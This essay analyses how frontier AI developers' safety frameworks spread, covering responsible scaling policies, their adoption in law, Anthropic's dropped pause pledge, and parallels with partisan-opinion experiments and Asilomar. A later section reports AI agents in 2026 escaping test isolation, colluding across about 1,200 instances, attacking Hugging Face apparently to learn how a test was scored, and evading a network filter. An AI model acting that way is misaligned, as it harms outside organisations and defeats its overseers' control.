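If a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, its developer would have to keep users from getting that help and protect the model's weights from theft. The developer would not release the model, even to its own staff, if it could not prevent this misuse. If it could not protect the weights, it would stop developing models with such capabilities until its security improved.

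The proposal also let a developer carry on if competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

ARC Evals credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design of its framework, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published the framework, but Anthropic acknowledged that the framework had inspired its policy. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The policy implicitly required the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models.

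The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes this as setting risk thresholds and safeguards in advance, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) reports that six companies had answered by 27 October.

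In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised to rate its models from low to critical on four kinds of risk, and to release only those that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. On 17 May 2024, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented Google DeepMind's policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. (Dafoe also argues that competition forces societies to adopt new technology.) A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

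Legislators then turned part of this into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have similar requirements. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. An early voluntary practice can therefore become hard to abandon. But he thinks no government has come close to requiring developers to pause under particular conditions, which was the most demanding part of the original idea.

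### What the two explanations predict

Shared pressures and spread from a few people both predict that many companies would end up with policies. They differ on the details.

| | Shared pressures | Spread from a few people |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Policies appear when models become worrying or governments ask for assurances | Policies appear soon after the first one, among companies that know about it |
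| Wording | Similar aims in different words | The same terms and structure, including arbitrary ones |
| Independent origins | Some developers write policies without contact with the first authors | Nearly every policy leads back to the same authors |

The timing fits both explanations. OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. In September 2023, ARC Evals correctly predicted that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, but it was also working to bring that about.

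The other companies mostly kept to the governments' timetable. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which was the deadline set in the Seoul commitments. Britain had announced the first summit in June 2023, before any company had a framework, so in a rerun without ARC Evals, ministers would probably still have asked companies for some kind of safety policy that autumn. Leading companies had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and OpenAI described its framework as one way of meeting them.

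Shared wording is better evidence of borrowing. ARC Evals used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The same phrase appears in an OpenAI announcement from October 2023, which Automation Inside reproduced, and in the policy of Magic, which develops coding models. People working separately might well worry about the same ability but would be unlikely to give it the same four-word name. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is also similar to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft uses the same four ratings as OpenAI, from low to critical, but that is weaker evidence because security engineers had long rated software flaws this way.

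The policies differ more in substance. METR found that all twelve include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine include capability thresholds, and only eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework covers insecure code and illegal discrimination as well as malicious use. Several companies seem to have promised a framework and then written one that suited their business, which is roughly what we would expect if they were responding to the same pressure.

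Independent origins are hard to find. In May 2023, before either Anthropic or ARC Evals had published, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide about training and release. The paper's authors include Christiano, Dafoe and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not a separate source. METR has since helped to spread the idea directly. In *Published company policies*, it provides example drafts and offers to talk to developers who are considering a framework.

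If history were rerun from early 2023, large developers would therefore probably still publish safety policies of some kind. The specific design they adopted, which set thresholds, required matching safeguards and called for a pause if those were not ready, depended much more on a small group of people who knew one another. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested one alternative to the US Senate, in which a government agency would license the most capable models. If officials had pursued that first, companies might have spent the following year arguing over licence terms.

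### China

Chinese developers provide a partial test, because they build similar models under a different government. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. None of the three had published a framework when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but twelve of the other seventeen signatories had.

This counts against the idea that capable models are enough to make companies write such policies. But Chinese models were somewhat less capable, and Chinese developers already answered to regulators who cared more about what chatbots said.

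Chinese organisations have also produced their own commitments. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The following month, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted that they closely resembled the promises made in Seoul. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, released a frontier risk framework with "red lines" for intolerable dangers and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Both documents came after Seoul, and Concordia works closely with safety researchers abroad, so Galton's problem applies to them too.

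### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but slower studies gave ambiguous results. Second, the American government had become less interested in regulation. Third, a single company might not be able to achieve the next level of safeguards. For example, a RAND report had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model's weights against the most capable states.

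Karnofsky, who had helped devise the policy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on the new version, which removed the policy's best-known feature. He had pushed for the change for about a year. Most of his reasons would apply to anyone in his position, so the reversal may not have depended on him. He expected some competitors to treat a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity. He had also felt pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because crossing one could have forced the company to stop.

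He adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and the 2023 escape clause supports this claim. The blogger thezvi is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and lists a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous as one of the abandoned commitments.

Other parts of the policy survived or grew. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a plan for improving its safeguards, and in some cases outside experts must review the report. Karnofsky believes that without something much like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He is judging a project he worked on, but he describes in some detail how the policy got busy teams across the company to cooperate.

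A company can publish risk reports without losing much to its competitors, but it could lose its position if it paused development alone. If that is why the commitment to publish reports lasted and the commitment to pause did not, an unconditional pledge to pause would be hard to keep in most reruns, even those in which several companies made one at first.

After Anthropic weakened its safety policies, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its own framework in an April 2026 update, adding a new set of capability levels to track. This is weak evidence against the view that companies mainly copy the leader, because it covers only one company over two months.

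### Pauses after the breaches of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April.

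Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes halting reinforcement learning for two weeks on models the company was preparing to release and delaying its largest planned run for longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes pausing some of the company's riskier training for several weeks.

Anthropic paused six months after dropping its pledge to do so, which suggests that a visible accident can matter more than a promise. But the pauses were short and partial, so they don't contradict Karnofsky's prediction in February that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

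OpenAI's framework may also have played a part. It requires safeguards during development, not just at release, once a model reaches the critical level. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and Reuters reported that the company had stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The breach and the rating came within a month of each other, so it is hard to know how OpenAI would have responded to either alone.

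On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same, clearly in response, so the two pledges are not independent evidence that companies would make such a promise. ARC Evals had already asked for outside scrutiny in 2023, and Anthropic had promised some external review in February. The breaches gave both companies a reason to go further, though outside scrutiny still had limits, as the evidence missing from METR's November report on Anthropic showed.

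### Whether the breaches would happen again

If the breaches led to the pauses and pledges, those responses are no more likely than the breaches to happen again if history were rerun. Several developers had similar incidents within months, which suggests a common cause. All of them were giving capable agents difficult tasks in systems that did not isolate the agents properly. But the incidents at Meta and Google occurred in tests by the same contractor, Irregular, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

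Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have a 30% chance of such a breach in a given year. If the chances are independent, at least one breach occurs in 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%, of reruns. If two developers share a contractor and the same mistake would affect both, there are in effect three independent chances, and the figure falls to 66%.

A breach serious enough to stop training is presumably rarer. If each of four developers independently has a 5% chance of one, at least one occurs in only 19% of reruns. Hundreds of agents attacking a well-known company was a much more alarming story than a single agent reaching the wrong server would have been. In many reruns, the first breaches might have been too minor to change anyone's plans, at least for another year.

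The breaches also depended partly on the safety frameworks. Developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks because their policies call for checks for dangerous capabilities, and the agents got out during such tests. A rerun without frameworks might have had fewer such tests and so fewer accidents during them, but it would still have had accidents. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during ordinary training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models.

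### Which side supports safety rules

Laws on AI safety also need political support, and chance may partly determine which party provides it. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested this with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans in two experiments modeled on the Music Lab. They randomly assigned participants to ten separate worlds and asked them whether they agreed with statements on issues that did not yet divide the parties much, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies.

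In eight of the worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it and in red if Republicans had. In the other two, participants learned nothing about earlier answers. The colours more than doubled the gap between the parties in the first experiment. They also made it much harder to predict which party would be in favour. For 13 of the 20 statements, the party more in favour differed from world to world. Between any two of the eight worlds, the parties swapped sides 49% of the time, about as often as they would by chance.

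The first ten people to answer had a large influence. The gap between the parties among them correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later, accounting for about 45% of the variation. The gap in the worlds without colours, which reflects a statement's own appeal to each party, had a correlation of only 0.18 (elsewhere the paper gives 0.43).

In the second experiment, participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree. They first had to choose an explanation for their party's position, which seems to have made them think harder about the statement. Early answers then mattered less (a correlation of 0.42), and the statement's own appeal mattered more (0.69).

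Macy and colleagues also designed the experiment so that early leads would last. Participants saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, so one person who went against their party usually didn't change what the next participant saw. The researchers argue this is realistic, since people often know which party backs a policy without knowing how popular it is. But participants saw no news or campaigns and had nothing at stake in the policies.

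AI safety was a fairly new issue for most voters in 2023, so a rerun from then could plausibly put the parties on different sides of issues such as compulsory testing. Party positions can also change quickly in real life. When Richard Nixon introduced wage and price controls in 1971, many ordinary Republicans came to support a policy their party had opposed. Still, the parties already had different attitudes to regulating business, AI companies can lobby both of them, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face gives people something to consider besides their party's position. These three factors make AI policy more like the second experiment than the first.

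The experiment is a poorer guide to what companies do, because they have money at stake. A company's managers may care much more about whether a policy could force them to stop training than about whether it has four levels or five. Early examples should therefore have the most influence on the choices that matter least to managers. In the published frameworks, the names and categories seem to have spread more easily than the conditions for halting development.

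### The Asilomar conference

Biologists faced a similar question in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put off the experiment.

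Two years later, scientists at another meeting heard about an easier way to splice genes and asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee called in July 1974 for a voluntary halt to some experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the halt with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, issued guidelines in 1976 with four levels of physical containment. These levels were a forerunner of the biosafety levels, on which Anthropic based its own safety levels, so the two cases are not entirely separate.

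Historians disagree about how much to credit individuals. Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) follows the scientists closely, including Pollack's call to Berg. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) puts more weight on interests and institutions. In her account, leading scientists treated the problem as one of laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering. This helped them keep control of the rules. Governments then relaxed the controls as industry became interested and countries worried about falling behind.

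The warnings of 1971 and 1973 came from different people, so someone would probably have warned of the risks in most reruns. A halt is less certain, because it required respected researchers to be willing to delay work in their own field. Britain's Medical Research Council also told its scientists to stop, but only after Berg's committee had published its appeal, so its decision is not evidence that the British would have stopped unprompted.

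The halt lasted about seven months, and scientists seem to have kept to it. They had advantages that AI developers lack. Few companies were competing to use the technique in 1974, and the NIH could later withhold grants from laboratories that ignored its rules. Even with the same people and warnings, a halt would have been harder to arrange ten years later, when biotechnology companies had investors to satisfy.
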